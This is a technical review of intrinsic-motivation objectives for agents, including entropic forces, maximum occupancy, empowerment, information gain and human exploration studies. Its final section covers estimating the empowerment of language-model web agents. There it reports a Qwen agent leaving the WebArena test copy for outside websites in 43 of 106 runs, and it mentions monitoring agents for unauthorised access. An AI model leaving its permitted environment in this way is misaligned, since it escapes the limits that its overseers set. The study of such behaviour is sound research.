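The idea of causal entropic forces comes from physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back partly because its long molecules can be tangled in many more ways than they can be straight. Physicists call this an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, applied the idea to whole future paths instead of present arrangements:

S(x₀, τ) = −k Σ p(path | x₀) ln p(path | x₀)

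F(x₀, τ) = T × the slope of S at x₀

The sum (an integral in the original) covers every path of duration τ that starts at x₀, k is a physical constant, and T sets the strength of the force. The force pushes the system toward places where S is higher. An agent could estimate the force by simulating many random futures and favouring the initial pushes that lead to the most varied ones. The agent needs a model of its world, but no value function or memory of where it has been.

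Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre.
- A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it upright, although the force acted only on the cart.
- A large disc, standing in for an animal, couldn't fit into a tube that held a small disc. It knocked another small disc into the tube, which released the first one.
- Two discs in separate compartments had to pull on both ends of a string to bring an object within reach. They lined up, pulled together and then pushed the object around.

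The behaviour appeared only when the horizon τ was long enough. For the pole, τ had to exceed the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. The force also had to be strong compared with the energy needed to lift the pole.

The tool-use and cooperation results depend on the formula measuring the variety of paths for every moving part of the system, including parts that the force doesn't act on. Releasing a trapped object therefore raises the score. Klyubin and colleagues' box similarly raised empowerment once the agent could both push and sense it. In the string puzzle, both discs moved toward greater variety in the whole system's futures, so they in effect shared a goal, which makes their cooperation less surprising. Wissner-Gross and Freer also chose the weights and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone.

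A more basic objection is that the formula shouldn't produce any force in these systems. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, points out that the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If the random pushes are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system is. If a step adds 2 bits, for example, a ten-step path has 20 bits whether it starts in the middle of the box or next to a wall. The slope of S is then zero, so there is no force. The walls don't change this, because the particle bounces off them and each path that bounces mirrors one that would have carried on. Absorbing walls would create a force, but the behaviour would then come from the walls.

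Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but not those for the particle or the pole. In continuous time the entropy becomes infinite, and though it can be replaced by a comparison with some reference motion, the original paper doesn't specify one. The simulated discs may have moved as reported, but it is unclear what quantity the simulations were increasing, so they are weak evidence that variety of futures produces intelligent behaviour.

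The public argument was mostly about bigger claims made about the work. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised it in the New Yorker. Ball (2013), who had first defended it, decided in *Stuck in the middle again* that their main target was what Wissner-Gross had said about it elsewhere, especially in a video for his start-up. Inside Science reported the researchers' suggestion that intelligence stems from an impulse to seize control of future events, but the formula doesn't measure control, because it counts varied futures whether or not the agent can choose between them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) reintroduces control by adding an action that perturbs the system at the start of each path, and shows that this variant is a special case of a generalised form of empowerment.

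### Occupying future actions and states

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reverse the usual view that animals explore in order to find rewards. They propose that food and safety matter because they let an animal keep moving in varied ways. Their agent maximises

V(s) = expected value of Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

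The first term measures the variety of the agent's actions, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights of the two terms are α and β, and β is zero in most of the experiments.

Entropy follows from three requirements. A rarer path must count for more, the measure must change smoothly with the path's probability, and the gains from successive steps must add up. Only a logarithm meets all three. For example, if two steps have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the path has a probability of 1/8, and its gain of 3 bits is the sum of the steps' gains of 1 bit and 2 bits.

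When every action has a certain result, β makes no difference. With α = 1 and values in bits, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = log₂ Σ 2^(γV(s′))

where the sum covers the actions available in s. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to 2^(γV(s′)), so it keeps some variety but favours actions that lead to valuable states. The value of a state depends on the choices that come after it:

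| What follows | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One continuation at every step, for ever | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Five forced steps, then two choices at every step | 5.9 bits | 95.1 bits |
| Two choices at every step | 10 bits | 100 bits |
| Five choices at every step | 23.2 bits | 232 bits |

Death is an *absorbing state*, one that the agent can never leave. The only action there is to stay put, so the agent loses everything it would have earned at later steps. Starvation has the same effect when the state includes the agent's energy and an agent with no energy can't move. By contrast, a robot in the middle of its room has a two-step empowerment of 3.70 bits, so dying can lower its empowerment score by at most that amount.

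Suppose a junction has one door to a fatal pit and one to a hall with two choices at every step. With γ = 0.9, the robot enters the pit once in 513 times. With γ = 0.5, the hall is worth only 2 bits and the robot enters the pit one time in three. The robot therefore needs a long horizon to avoid the pit reliably. Survival alone adds no value, so a safe loop with no choices is worth exactly as much as the pit.

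Planning over this long horizon takes fairly little computation in a small world. Occupancy adds up step by step, so a program can calculate the value of each state from those of its neighbours. Empowerment over a longer sequence isn't a sum of one-step empowerments, and the program has to calculate it separately for each state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* uses a grid of 25 cells, but the agent's energy and its beliefs about two food sources bring the number of states to 93,775. With a horizon of roughly 100 steps, the occupancy calculation took about 250 rounds, or about 117 million updates. Five-step empowerment requires 293 million action sequences, and ten-step empowerment would require 916 billion, so the researchers didn't attempt it.

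The occupancy agent has no goal, but it still plans far ahead, using a value function.

### Food, a predator and a swinging pole

In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' first experiment, the agent lived in four connected rooms of five by five cells, and each room had food in a corner. The agent had nine actions, could store up to 100 units of energy, and used one unit at every step. The comparison agent got a reward for every step it stayed alive, plus a tiny bonus for food. To make its behavior varied too, the researchers had it act at random 45% of the time, the level at which it survived as long as the occupancy agent.

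The occupancy agent stored energy and travelled through all four rooms, visiting every cell unless the food gave it too little energy. When it was low on energy, it went straight to the food. The survival agent, used for comparison, stayed near one food source most of the time, and an agent that moved purely at random starved before it had seen much. The comparison favours the occupancy agent somewhat, because that agent could vary its behaviour when it had energy to spare, whereas the survival agent acted randomly as often in danger as in safety.

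In the second experiment, a mouse had a small home that a cat couldn't enter, and the only food was outside. The occupancy mouse often teased the cat and then led it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for survival also led the cat around the obstacle, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. The occupancy mouse also took more risks near the cat when it was close to starving.

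This is power-like behaviour, since the mouse gains access to food by changing where the cat goes. But a plain reward for survival also produced this behaviour, so rewarding occupancy added only the variety.

The objectives differ more clearly in the cart-and-pole task. An episode ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge of its track. The survival agent held the pole nearly upright, as empowerment agents do. The occupancy agent kept swinging it from side to side within those limits. Both could keep the pole from falling, but the occupancy agent used the upright position only as a safe starting point for other movements.

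Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot. Its world is too large to calculate the values exactly, so neural networks learned them from experience, with falling over as an absorbing state. The robot learned to stay up, walk, jump and spin, and it covered more ground than a robot rewarded for survival. When it could starve, it first walked directly to a food source and then wandered in different directions.

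### Spread without control

Noise can spread an agent over as many states as skill can. Coverage measures the total entropy of outcomes, H(S′), while empowerment subtracts the entropy due to noise, H(S′ | A).

Suppose an agent has nine actions, one for each of nine cells it can move to, and chooses among them at random. In an ordinary room every move works. In a slippery room half the moves work, and the other half take the agent to one of the nine cells at random. In a noisy room every move is random:

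| Room | Variety of outcomes | Noise | Empowerment | Occupancy reward, β = 0 | Occupancy reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.17 bits | 0 | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Slippery | 3.17 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.85 bits | 3.17 bits | 5.49 bits |
| Noisy | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 0 | 3.17 bits | 6.34 bits |

The agent spreads equally widely in all three rooms but has no control in the noisy one. The immediate occupancy reward is the same in all three rooms with β = 0, and higher in the noisy room with β = 1.

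Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy in this way. The agent spent more time there as β increased, but less as its horizon grew, because it couldn't reliably reach food from a room where its moves had no effect. An agent that couldn't starve would not have this reason to avoid noise.

In another experiment, the agent could open or close a fence around a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1. The researchers describe leaving it open as a basic form of altruism, but the agent was responding to the pet's unpredictable position and would presumably have done the same for a ball blown about by the wind.

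Even without noise, occupancy and empowerment differ. When β is zero, the objective counts available actions, not their effects, much like the mobility term in a chess program. An agent with a hundred buttons that do nothing would earn 6.64 bits per step but have no empowerment. In the four-room world, the agent had fewer actions next to a wall because the researchers removed moves into walls. The robot from the earlier examples has five actions everywhere, so with β = 0 it would have no reason to leave its corner for the middle and would wander at random.

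Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β would approximate empowerment by penalising unpredictable results, but they don't pursue the idea. A negative β would solve the noisy-room problem, but the agent would still get the full reward for the hundred buttons.

### Skills that cover ground

Coverage comes closer to control when the agent can select where it goes. *METRA* (2023) trains a set of skills for this purpose. As in SEE, the Crafter agent's method, a code z selects a skill and a network φ places each state on a learned map. The reward is

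r = z · [φ(s′) − φ(s)]

and φ may change by at most 1 in a single step. A skill earns reward by moving across the map in the direction of its code, and because of the limit, two states can be far apart on the map only if it takes many steps to get from one to the other. A lamp that flickers changes the picture a great deal, but its two states are one step apart, so they can't be far apart on the map. Under simplifying assumptions, the method is equivalent to principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, with distances measured in steps.

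The codes also prevent drift from earning reward on average. If a current carries a raft east whatever skill it uses, the agent gains as much reward under eastward codes as it loses under westward ones, so the average is zero. To send the agent to a particular goal, a user subtracts the agent's current position on the map from the goal's position and uses the resulting direction as the code, with no further training. This is control in the full sense, because choosing a different code changes the outcome.

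SEE continued this approach in 2026. When λ is zero, it also rewards movement in the direction of the code, but without the same explicit limit on φ. SEE did best in Crafter when λ stayed at zero, so much of what the agent achieved there seems to come from using selectable skills to reach many states.

### Entropy with a constraint

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that these objectives all maximise entropy subject to some constraint. For empowerment, the constraint is that outcomes must remain controllable. In active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, the agent must also keep to the kinds of observation it expects or prefers, such as a normal body temperature.

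Kiefer finds a hidden constraint in how the maximum occupancy principle treats death. The experiments give a dead agent zero entropy forever. But a dead body decays and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent that simply maximised entropy should find death attractive. The agent in the experiments avoids death only because the researchers separated its actions from the rest of the world and decided that a dead agent takes no actions.

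If a dead agent's body drifted at random among nine cells, then with β = 1 and γ = 0.99, being dead would be worth 317 bits, the same as being alive in an ordinary room with nine reliable moves. With β = 0, the drift adds no value and death is still worth zero. Most of the published experiments use β = 0, so the drift would not affect their results, but the agent tries to survive because of how the researchers defined its actions.

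Placing the objectives in one family explains why they often lead to similar behaviour, such as avoiding death and staying near food. It doesn't predict which behaviour an agent will show, because that depends on the constraint. With entropy alone as the objective, an agent that drifted between states at random could score as well as one that controlled where it went.

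## Novelty, information gain and empowerment compared in the same worlds

Most researchers tested each objective in worlds that suited it, so the objectives are hard to compare. *Merits of curiosity* (2024) compares six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, information gain, empowerment and maximum occupancy, by simulating agents in the same artificially generated environments. No reward was best everywhere. The ranking depended heavily on the environment's layout and on the measure of success, such as finding many states or learning an accurate model. Comparisons in the same world are still useful because they show how agents with different rewards handle the same dangers and opportunities.

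### A grid of lava, ice and walls

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built a grid where lava kills the agent, ice makes its moves unpredictable and walls block its way. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It starts in the upper right corner and has to leave through a gap between walls and lava. From there it can reach a larger area by a shortcut across the ice or a longer route on firm ground.

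The first version of the agent is *tabular*, meaning that it keeps a table of what followed each action in each state. A state is a position plus the direction the agent faces. The agent turns its counts into predictions and uses them to plan toward future reward, so the only difference between the agents is the reward itself. The program bases novelty on visit counts and calculates one-step empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. *Information gain* is the amount that the agent expects its predictions to change if it tries an action once more:

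IG(s, a) = expected value of Σ p_new(s′) log₂ [p_new(s′) / p_old(s′)]

Here p_old is the prediction before the new observation and p_new is the prediction after it. Each agent ran for 10,000 steps, and the researchers repeated this five times per reward.

The information-gain agent discovered the most states but often died. It can learn a predictable result from one observation, but it needs many to learn the odds of each outcome on ice. It therefore kept returning to the ice, and sometimes slipped into the lava. In theory, information gain avoids the noisy-television problem because the reward fades once the agent knows the odds, but in this world learning them was dangerous. Dying also set the agent back little, since it started again with everything it had learned.

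The empowerment agent stayed in its starting state and never died. Its three actions have three different results even in front of a wall, where moving forward changes nothing but turning changes its direction. Any state with predictable results therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the maximum for three actions, and the starting state already had this. Unfamiliar states had an estimated empowerment of zero because the agent's model predicts random results for untried actions.

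Empowerment doesn't always keep an agent in its corner. The robot in the empty room left its corner because it knew the layout and measured its options two steps ahead. The agent in the lava grid had to learn the layout and measured its options only one step ahead, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a short horizon from the effect of not knowing the layout.

### Adding the two rewards together

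Mantiuk and colleagues then rewarded an agent with the sum of information gain and empowerment. In a world of 300 states, the rewards would be roughly as follows:

| Where the agent is | Information gain | Empowerment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground it knows well | Near 0 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| A place where it has tried nothing | About 8 bits | 0 | About 8 bits |
| Ice it knows well | Near 0 | Low | Low |

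The combined reward first gives the agent a strong reason to try something new. Once the agent has learned that a place is slippery, it earns more reward on firm ground, even if it has nothing left to learn there. This agent explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than the information-gain agent.

Whether that makes it the better explorer depends on the consequences of dying. In a simulator that restarts at once, the information-gain agent's larger number of discoveries may matter more, but a physical robot might not survive its first mistake. The ratio is also undefined for the pure empowerment agent, which never died.

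The second version used Dreamer, an agent that learns to compress images into short codes and to predict the next code. After a million steps, the Dreamer agent with an empowerment reward had explored its starting room but hadn't got through the gap. Combining the rewards helped less than it had with the tabular agent.

The information-gain reward also worked differently in Dreamer. To save computation, Mantiuk and colleagues calculated it after each step by comparing the predicted code with the code the agent inferred from the new image. The two differ after any random event, even if the agent already knows the odds, so this version rewards noise much as prediction error does. In a harmless world with randomly moving walls, the agent saw many different things but seldom reached the goal, because it stayed near its starting area and followed the random movements.

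### Training in one world and testing in another

Mantiuk and colleagues also trained Dreamer agents in four simpler kinds of world, each either harmless or harmful and either predictable or random. Training used only the intrinsic rewards. The agents then entered new layouts of the same kind, where they received only task rewards and penalties.

Testing five objectives in four kinds of world gave 20 average scores. Fifteen were between 0.70 and 0.88. The other five, all from a harmful world, were between −0.39 and −0.22, so no objective prepared the agent well for it. Novelty and information gain did best in predictable worlds, and empowerment did better in random ones. The two combinations, a sum and a product of information gain and empowerment, generally did as well as the single rewards or better. Many of the differences were small, though, so the scores are weaker evidence for combining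 rewards than the difference in deaths in the lava grid.

The agents' behaviour during training helps explain the scores. In predictable worlds, the empowerment agent settled far from obstacles or near its starting point. In random worlds, walls and balls kept moving, so standing still didn't preserve its control and it roamed continuously. The novelty agent saw the least variety. Its codes kept changing slightly as Dreamer learned, so familiar places still counted as new and it had little reason to travel.

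In larger simulated worlds, Garg and colleagues added an empowerment bonus to agents that already had an RND novelty bonus. The agents got better at moving a block, steering an ant through a maze and crossing a maze that contained teleporters. They estimated empowerment from earlier recordings, so the agent could know that a distant junction offered control without having been there, which the tabular agent in the lava grid could not.

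### Guarding control and acquiring it

A longer horizon doesn't always make an empowerment agent explore. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the first step, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display. Or it can keep the display, which responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

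An agent that maximises empowerment keeps the display, whatever fixed number of steps it measures empowerment over. Pressing a button reliably changes the digit, which gives the agent one bit of empowerment whenever the display is active, while nothing it does can affect the alarm. Agents rewarded for surprise also keep the display, because of the random colours, and so do agents with a count-based novelty bonus if they sum the bonus over at least 64 steps.

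An information-gain agent that discounts future rewards inspects the machine. If the alarm is equally likely to ring or not, inspecting gives the agent one bit of information immediately. Without discounting, the agent has no preference between inspecting and waiting to hear whether the alarm rings, since it would eventually learn the same amount either way.

The agent's choice also depends on how learning is measured. In another example, an agent faces 16 equally likely possibilities. One action reveals the true one immediately, and another halves the list three times, leaving two. Information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 bits for the second. A reward that adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities is 1.875 for the first and 3 for the second, so an agent maximizing that reward picks the second action even though it learns less.

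Viteri and colleagues designed these examples to separate the rewards, so the examples don't show how often such conflicts occur elsewhere. But the calculations use the best possible policy for each reward, so poor training can't explain the failures.

In both the lava grid and the alarm example, the empowerment agent protects a small amount of control that it is sure of. It is rewarded for what it can do now, as far as it knows, but not for finding out whether it could do more elsewhere. An agent rewarded for information, by contrast, may discover a tool or a route that gives it more control, but it isn't rewarded for keeping the tool or staying alive to use it.

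Power-like behaviour usually requires both empowerment and a drive to explore. The block-world agent that built bridges and tunnels didn't need a separate drive to explore, because it had an exact model and a 15-step horizon. When an agent must learn how its world works, something besides empowerment has to lead it to new kinds of control. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues relied on a strong exploration incentive early in training to do this.

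### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

People may change the balance between exploration and control as they learn. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several kinds of trained agent in a slightly simplified version of Crafter. None of the people had seen the game before. They watched a video about the controller, then played for up to 20 minutes with no goal and no visible score. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300.

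The researchers trained 13 agents with each of three rewards for a million steps. APT, an entropy reward, encourages agents to reach varied states, while NovelD rewards crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. The third directly rewarded the game's achievements. The researchers didn't train an empowerment agent because computing empowerment at this scale would have taken too long. The later agent of Ji and colleagues can't be used in its place in this comparison, since it had about a thousand times as much training.

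Adults explored further than both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on every measure. Children did about as well as NovelD, except that they covered more of the map. In an earlier version of the study, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) reported that agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach a similar level. People had an advantage because they knew what trees and axes are for. Many had also played Minecraft, but the researchers found that this experience made little difference to their performance.

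Lidayan and colleagues also measured how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player had achieved. They reduced the state to what the player was facing, what the player carried and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. They left out movements and counted which state followed each remaining action. From these counts they calculated one-step empowerment for every state, treating untried actions as equally likely to lead to any state, and added up the results. The total therefore reflects control the player had experienced.

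Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the more useful guide early on, and empowerment later, when a player has seen most kinds of state but is still learning how to influence them.

The two measures would tend to differ in this way even if the players' motives never changed. If a player goes from 100 equally visited states to 200, entropy rises by only 1 bit, from 6.64 to 7.64, while total empowerment doubles if each state contributes the same amount. A steady rise in total empowerment could come just from a player trying more things in more situations.

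Among adults, all three measures correlated with achievements, although the earlier version had found no consistent link for information gain. Among children, entropy and empowerment also correlated with achievements, but the link with information gain was weaker. Information gain depended only on how often a player had tried an action in a state, so a first attempt that did nothing counted as much as one that made a pickaxe. The link may have been weaker among children because they tried many actions that didn't work.

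These correlations don't show that people pursue empowerment. Making a pickaxe is an achievement, and it also creates new states in which the player can do new things, so a player who wanted only the pickaxe would score higher on both. NovelD agents had more empowerment than the children without being rewarded for it. Setting goals is another possible explanation. In ten children who talked to themselves while playing, the share of remarks that expressed a goal correlated at 0.80 with their average achievements, though the sample is very small and the children who did well may have had more to say about their plans.

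*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) gives more direct evidence that people notice control. It reports that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable and how varied outcomes are when they intervene to find out what causes what. However, people could use control as a clue to causes without trying to maximize it.

### Choosing what to make in Little Alchemy

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked at individual choices instead of total scores. In Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with earth, fire, water and air and combines two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The data covered 29,493 players and 4,691,033 attempts. On average, a player made 158 attempts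 and found 51 elements.

The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements a player can make with it in one further combination. Clay and life make a human, which can be used to make 83 other elements, while space and life make an alien, which can be used to make one. Because this measure counts options, it is closer to mobility in chess than to mutual information.

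Players don't know the full list of combinations, so Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to guess from the elements' names which combinations would work and what they would produce. The value of a combination was

chance of success × expected number of elements that the result can lead to

A combination with a 20% chance of making a human would be worth 0.2 × 83 = 16.6, far more than one with a 90% chance of making an alien.

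They then compared each choice with a random combination the same player could have tried. The best model combined empowerment (coefficient 0.38) with a preference for elements the player had rarely used (0.22). Players also tended to keep playing after making elements with many uses, but they were more likely to stop after successes in general.

A simpler explanation is that players want their combinations to work. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that a model based only on the chance of success also described players' choices well. To separate the two explanations, they compared successful choices only with other successful combinations and failed choices only with other failures. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, but its coefficient was only 0.08. The result supports some preference for elements with many uses, but much of the original effect may have come from a preference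 for success.

In another experiment, 97 people played a smaller version of the game with ordinary names and pictures, and 98 played the same version with nonsense names and scrambled pictures, which kept them from using what they knew about the elements. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 with ordinary names and −0.05 with nonsense names, while the coefficient for preferring rarely used elements was 0.09 in both. People could guess that the element "human" would be useful, but not that "flank" would, so without a model of the world they relied on trying elements they hadn't used much.

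The ability to judge what will be useful may also differ with age. Earlier research had found that children are more likely than adults to seek out uncertainty. Brändle, Kessler and colleagues used the game to compare the two groups in *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*. They note that this difference may partly reflect children's different experience and assumptions.

Little Alchemy tests only how people acquire options, because players never lose an element once they have made it. A failed combination uses up only one attempt, and the game has no hazards such as lava. If failed combinations also used up their ingredients, researchers could test whether players still try to make useful new elements when doing so risks the ones they already have.

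## Language-model agents: measuring control over websites and tools

Players of Little Alchemy could aim for useful elements because they knew what the words meant. Language models have learned much of the same knowledge from text, and as agents they can use it on websites and with software tools. At each turn, a program gives the model a written description of its situation, the model writes an action, and the program carries out the action and returns a new description. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much control such agents exercise.

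None of the agents was trained to increase its empowerment, so the experiments measured how much control agents had while working on ordinary tasks. The results can't show what an agent would do if control earned it a reward. The models also date from 2024 (GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini) and 2025 (o3), so their low success rates are weak evidence of how well agents perform in late 2026.

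Most tests of language-model agents count completed tasks. People have to write those tasks, and the tests miss any ability that no task requires. Song and colleagues hypothesize that empowerment, which needs no list of goals, tracks general ability, partly because a theoretical bound links it to average reward over many goals.

### How EELMA works

Their method, EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), estimates effective empowerment, averaged over the states an agent visits:

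Effective empowerment = average over s of I(A; S₊ | s)

A is the agent's next action, and S₊ is the state at a random later moment. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero in that state, however many other actions it could take. Garg and colleagues point out that such estimates can fall far below the maximum control an agent could have. A low score doesn't show that an agent lacks access, because the agent may hold an administrator's password and never use it.

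Counting outcomes, as in the maze experiments, doesn't work well with text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe one state, but a program that compares strings would count two. EELMA learns to compare descriptions instead:

1. The program takes recorded runs and draws sets of three items: an observation, the action that followed, and a later observation from the same run.
2. A pretrained text model, with a small trainable addition, turns each text into 32 numbers.
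3. One network learns to score how well a later observation fits the current one. During training, it has to pick the true later observation out of a batch of 256.
4. A second score does the same but also takes the action into account.
5. The program subtracts the first score from the second and averages the result over many examples.

Researchers call this kind of training contrastive, because it contrasts true pairs with false ones. If o is the current observation, a the action and o₊ the later observation, the two scores approximate

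with the action: log [p(o₊ | o, a) / p(o₊)]

without it: log [p(o₊ | o) / p(o₊)]

Subtracting the score without the action from the score with it removes p(o₊), which would be very hard to estimate for whole web pages, and leaves log [p(o₊ | o, a) / p(o₊ | o)]. Suppose an account page makes up 1% of all later observations, 20% of those that follow the login page, and 80% of those that follow a correct password there. The scores are then log₂ 80 = 6.32 bits with the action and log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits without it. The difference of 2 bits is the information the password adds about this outcome.

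The subtraction doesn't distinguish what an action causes from what it only predicts. Song and colleagues gave the agents many goals so that they would act differently in the same place, but the goal isn't an input to the estimator. An agent that types "printer" into a search box will probably look at printers later, partly because of the search and partly because its task is about printers. EELMA counts both influences as the action's effect. The early maze calculations avoided this problem because they computed the effects of each action sequence.

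### Agreement with exact values in small games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games with known states, a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three rods. In these games, they could also calculate effective empowerment directly by counting what followed each action. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct values was between 0.80 and 0.94. Empowerment was lowest when immovable boxes confined the agent to two cells, and higher when the agent could move the boxes, much as in the original box world of 2005.

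They then had another language model reword the descriptions. The table gives the typical error in bits (the root mean square error) for individual states:

| Method | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |

EELMA is clearly better than counting here, but the same paper also reports that, with varied wording, its average estimate for the Tower of Hanoi was 0.025 bits, while the direct value was 0.295. That average is 0.27 bits too low, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127 unless the two error figures weight the states differently or come from different runs.

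Asking a language model to estimate empowerment from the definition and the recorded transitions gave values 10 to 25 times too high. The comparison is unfair, though, because the prompt specified a score from 0 to 10, while the direct values are fractions of a bit.

When Song and colleagues stopped asking the model to reason in writing before each action, its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and available moves were the same, so the loss came entirely from how the agent chose its moves. Adding boxes or disks widened the gap between effective empowerment and the theoretical maximum.

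### Four websites and two customer-service desks

The larger test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and the open model Qwen2.5-32B on a code-hosting site (GitLab), a copy of the forum Reddit, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. The paper lists these results for the three OpenAI models:

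| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11% solved, 0.42 bits | 14% solved, 0.51 bits | 12% solved, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 5% solved, 0.42 bits | 14% solved, 0.71 bits | 17% solved, 0.39 bits |
| Shopping Admin | 9% solved, 0.36 bits | 15% solved, 0.46 bits | 17% solved, 0.36 bits |
| Shopping | 16% solved, 0.50 bits | 13% solved, 0.69 bits | 15% solved, 0.55 bits |

Song and colleagues compared empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 for GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, but each correlation rests on very few points. The published averages for the three OpenAI models alone give ordinary correlations in the same range (0.94, 0.86 and 0.83). GPT-4o comes first on both measures on all three sites, which accounts for most of the agreement. On GitLab and Reddit, the other two models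 are in opposite order on the two measures.

Discounting also makes the reward match empowerment more closely, because empowerment tracks quick success better than the number of tasks solved. On Reddit, o3 solved the most tasks of the three models but had the lowest empowerment. It needed about 20 steps per success, compared with 14 for GPT-4o, so its discounted reward was lower.

There was no clear relationship on the Shopping site. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there is working out prices, not reaching the right pages. The agents already had fairly high empowerment, so more of it wouldn't have helped.

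They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, where agents deal with customer requests by calling software tools. Then they pooled all the results and compared empowerment with simpler scores for how varied an agent's behaviour is. These are the rank correlations with discounted reward:

| Score | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of visits | 0.16 | −0.71 |
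| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| State coverage | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Unique-state ratio | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment did best in both columns, but a correlation of 0.39 among 16 points could easily be chance, and so could 0.71 among six. The correlations for single websites were higher than 0.39, so a score from one site is a poor guide to ability on another. In τ-bench, better models made fewer different tool calls, so most of the diversity scores ranked better models below worse ones.

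The two τ-bench domains gave opposite results. On airline tasks, where the models passed 28–34%, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 and 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On retail tasks, where they passed only 3–7%, the smaller models had more empowerment because they made up invalid tool calls, which produced different error messages. The formula correctly gives an agent up to 6.64 bits of empowerment over a hundred useless buttons if each displays its own error message and the messages count as outcomes, even though the agent controls nothing that matters.

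Off-task browsing also inflated the score. In 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, Qwen left the test copy for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. It did poorly at the tasks, but its empowerment was comparable to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking, although they also attribute it to confusion between the copy and the original. Unlike the error messages, these were real pages that the agent could reach. The extra empowerment is an error when the goal is to predict task success, but it might be useful for monitoring agents for unauthorised access.

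### The login experiment

WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically. Song and colleagues switched this off in a modified version of Shopping Admin, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could use the main panel. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini never logged in.

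Song and colleagues then compared the scores of valid and invalid entries. Averaged first within each run, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094, a difference too large to put down to chance. The averages over individual entries show more detail:

| Entry | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458 entries) | 0.170 bits (22 entries) |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244 entries) | −0.152 bits (265 entries) |

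Most of the valid entries were usernames, which scored higher in general, and 92% of the invalid ones were passwords. The overall comparison therefore exaggerates the effect of getting an entry right. Among passwords alone, again averaged within runs, valid entries scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112, a smaller but still clear gap. The difference for usernames could be due to chance, because so few of them were invalid.

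Oddly, a valid username scored higher than a valid password, even though a username alone doesn't give access. One possible reason is that typing the right username predicts access without being enough to provide it. An agent that does so has probably read the page with the credentials and is about to type the right password too.

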